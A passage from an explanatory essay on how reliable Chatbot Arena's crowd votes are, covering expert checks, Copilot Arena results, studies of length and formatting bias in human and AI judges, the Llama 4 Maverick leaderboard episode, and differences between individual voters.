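LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. It thought experts disagreed with each other mostly over questions with no single right answer, and that the crowd disagreed with experts more often because voters missed factual errors.

The agreement rates are high partly because voters and experts both chose GPT-4 Turbo most of the time. Ignoring ties, if a voter and an expert chose it at the rates in the table but judged unrelated battles, they would still agree 67% to 75% of the time. The crowd's agreement with the experts was above that baseline in three of the four comparisons and slightly below it in the other. So the check is good evidence that the crowd could tell a strong model from a much weaker one, but not that a single vote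 usually picks the better answer.

The experts also preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-13B by a wider margin than the crowd did. The crowd's win rate corresponds to a lead of about 250 Arena points, and the experts' to about 350. Random mistakes by voters would shrink a lead like this without reversing it. But a taste that most voters share can reverse the order of two close models, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were at most about 13 points apart.

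LMSYS's check could not have detected voters' taste for formatted answers if the experts shared it. The experts were students who read the same answers as the voters, and using a search engine to check facts would not have removed a preference for formatting. If both groups favoured formatted answers, that shared preference would have made them agree more often.

### The same two models in a code editor

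In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), including Angelopoulos of Chatbot Arena, collected votes from programmers while they worked. Their add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code shows suggestions from two models, one above the other, and counts a vote when the user accepts one. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, including the versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-4o mini (July 2024) that Chatbot Arena had compared in July.

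DeepSeek Coder came first and Claude second, though their scores were too close to separate, and GPT-4o mini came last. Claude's Bradley-Terry strength was 0.06 and GPT-4o mini's was −0.15, with confidence intervals that were far apart. That difference implies that Claude should win 1/(1 + e^(−0.21)), or 55%, of direct comparisons with GPT-4o mini.

The programmers' real preference was probably stronger. They accepted the upper suggestion 86% of the time, and because the add-on put the models in random order, this habit pulled every model's win rate towards 50%. If the habit was equally strong whichever models were on screen, correcting for it would raise Claude's share to about 61%.

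Chi and colleagues found that programmers favoured longer suggestions too, but length did not explain the result. When they added suggestion length and response time to the regression, the two models' strengths stayed at 0.06 and −0.15.

A vote in the editor still doesn't show that the code was correct. The median user chose after seven seconds, which is enough time to read a few lines but not to test them. Chi and colleagues also ran a benchmark with no voters, in which models filled a gap in a finished program. On 1,640 such problems, Claude's best first-attempt success rate was 73.0% and GPT-4o mini's was 48.0%.

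Those rates depended heavily on the instructions. With standard prompts, Claude's best result was only 56.5% and GPT-4o mini's was 9.9%, mostly because the models repeated existing code or broke the required format. Unfamiliarity with the task may also explain part of the remaining 25-point gap. Filling gaps in code is common in an editor, but it made up only 2.6% of the coding requests on Chatbot Arena, so this benchmark is weak evidence of how the models handle the questions most Arena voters asked.

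GPT-4o mini ranked higher on public coding benchmarks than it did in the editor. Chi and colleagues suspected that small models had been trained on too many of the puzzle-like problems in those benchmarks. They found that Claude's win rate against four rivals was more than 16 percentage points higher on website and server work than on algorithm problems. GPT-4o mini's win rate was lower by at least that much against three rivals and higher against one.

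Chatbot Arena's coding category predicted the editor ranking better than the benchmarks did, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship). Its overall ranking had a correlation of 0.48, and the three benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. These figures are rough because they cover only ten models, but they suggest that chat votes help predict programmers' preferences, especially when the votes are about code.

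### Changing the style of an answer

LMSYS had hoped to run randomized trials of style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a similar experiment on 100 short English questions from Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4o answer each question, rewrite the answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. Three people compared the two rewrites, and the majority decided. Because both versions had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting were less likely to favour one of them.

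People chose the version with more list structure 89.5% of the time, the padded version 33.7% of the time, and the version with jargon 20.9% of the time. Each feature had about 90 pairs with a clear majority, so the margin of error is roughly six percentage points for structure and ten for padding.

These results help explain why length had far more weight than Markdown in LMSYS's regression. Long answers on the Arena usually contain more information, but the experiment lengthened answers without adding any, and people disliked the padding. This suggests that some of the regression's weight on length reflected a preference for the added information, a possibility LMSYS had acknowledged. The case for adjusting for formatting is stronger, because layout alone changed people's choices in the experiment.

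The experiment probably exaggerates how much formatting matters in an ordinary battle. Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants to pay attention to both content and formatting, and required them to justify each choice. Participants also compared versions of a single answer, which differed in little besides formatting. In a sample of existing preference data, where the answers differed in many ways, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer had structure. That preference is still substantial, but GPT-4o mini would benefit from it only in battles where its opponent used less structure.

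Careful expert readers might also prefer longer text. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better document in a pair was nearly always longer. They later had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one, by about the same number of words as it had been shorter. When twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs made 300 new comparisons, the better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

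Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of length by assuming that being longer had helped the better document as much as being shorter later hurt it:

length = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 percentage points

other quality = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 percentage points

On that assumption, about two-thirds of the better document's original advantage was associated with length. The rewritten documents may also have contained more useful analysis, so the lawyers were not necessarily wrong to choose them. But practising lawyers changed their choices when the length changed, so expert agreement doesn't rule out a bias towards length.

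Experts may be less swayed by length. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared how crowd workers and experts judged answers, including short correct ones and longer ones with factual errors. Both groups tended to prefer longer answers, but the experts did so less. The crowd workers gave similar scores to answers with different kinds of factual error, which suggests that they did little fact-checking. However, the instructions asked judges to reward detail, so some preference for longer answers was appropriate.

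Results from AI judges are a separate matter, although researchers often use them as a cheap substitute for people. In the padding experiment, automatic scoring models chose the padded answer 60.1% of the time, nearly twice as often as people did. In *Style Over Substance*, GPT-4 rated answers with several minor factual errors 110 points above short correct ones. In examples from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then reversed its choice when A gained bold text or lists. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) is also a study of AI judges. These studies are a good reason to distrust automatic rankings, but they can't show how often Arena voters make the same mistakes.

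### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta entered a chat-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the Arena. According to Goedecke's *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, this version seemed built to give very long answers full of emoji, and it ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. The Arena again published battles.

The comparison is useful because both versions came from the same model family, so they are less likely to differ greatly in knowledge than products of two companies. But besides changing the chat version's style, the tuning may have made it follow instructions better or refuse less, which would also have raised its rank. A drop of 30 places also gives little indication of how much the score changed.

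The case shows that a company can gain many places by tuning a model for the Arena without releasing that model to the public. GPT-4o mini's case differed because LMSYS collected new votes for the version that OpenAI sold.

The Llama 4 release was also part of a dispute over the Arena's rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the site before the release and argued that private testing and unequal access to data favoured large companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that even 50 private tests would add only about 11 points to a model's score at first. The dispute does not settle whether voters reward style too much, since they could do so even if every company had the same access.

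### Differences between voters

An overall score can also hide disagreement. If GPT-4o mini won 52% of its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most voters may have seen little difference, or two groups of nearly equal size may have had strong and opposite preferences. In the second case, the overall ranking would be a poor guide for people who preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used early Arena data to calculate a separate model ranking for each of 115 people who had voted in at least 25 battles. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings. With the Bradley-Terry model it was only 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. They concluded that overall rankings fail to represent most users.

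Much of that disagreement could be due to chance. The users asked an average of 59 questions, so each of the 20 models had about six battles per user. Two people with identical tastes could easily get different rankings from so few votes. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 can't reflect differences in taste, because both methods used the same votes.

Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive than Elo to individual preferences. It is also less stable with little data. A language model that wins its only two battles can receive an extreme Bradley-Terry strength, whereas their Elo calculation moved a rating by at most 32 points per battle. Comparing one half of a person's votes with the other half would help separate lasting tastes from luck.

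*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of votes on open-ended English questions, two of them from Chatbot Arena. Voters in both Arena sets favoured answers rich in information. In one set they also favoured figurative language and the way the answer presented its information, while in the other they favoured complex vocabulary and friendliness. The questions and models also differed, so changing tastes are only one possible explanation. A follow-up experiment linked these preferences to personality, but it had ten participants and can't establish much.

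### What the votes can measure

Goedecke's main objection to the Arena is that people can't judge answers beyond their own competence. He asked the site about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India and got two long answers that broadly agreed but emphasised different aims. He didn't know enough history to say which was better. He thinks voters could easily tell GPT-4 from GPT-3.5 but have much more trouble comparing models at or above GPT-4's level.

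A simple calculation shows how this could put a weaker model first. Suppose Claude's answer is better in 60% of battles and GPT-4o mini's looks better in 60%. Voters choose the better answer when they notice the difference and the better-looking one when they don't. If q is the share of battles in which they notice, Claude's share of wins is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

In this invented example, Claude wins 48% when q is 40% and 56% when q is 80%. Claude could therefore lose its lead because voters noticed fewer differences, even if neither model changed and voters' taste for formatting stayed the same.

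A voter doesn't have to be an expert to cast a useful vote, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Someone who can't write a spreadsheet formula can still see whether one gives the right total. The objection matters most when the voter has no quick way to check the answer, as with Goedecke's history question.

Angelopoulos defended the votes as a measure of what people like, which doesn't require voters to be right about the facts. The results from the code editor support a modest version of this defence, since chat votes predicted programmers' choices better than the benchmarks did. They also show its limits, because GPT-4o mini did so well in chat but came last in the editor.

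Style can also reasonably count as part of a useful answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, instructs its human judges to prefer better formatting, such as a travel itinerary split by day, when the user hasn't asked for a particular format. But it also instructs them to search the internet when they are unsure of the facts. Arena voters have no such instruction, so a neat itinerary can win even if it schedules a museum visit on a day the museum is closed.
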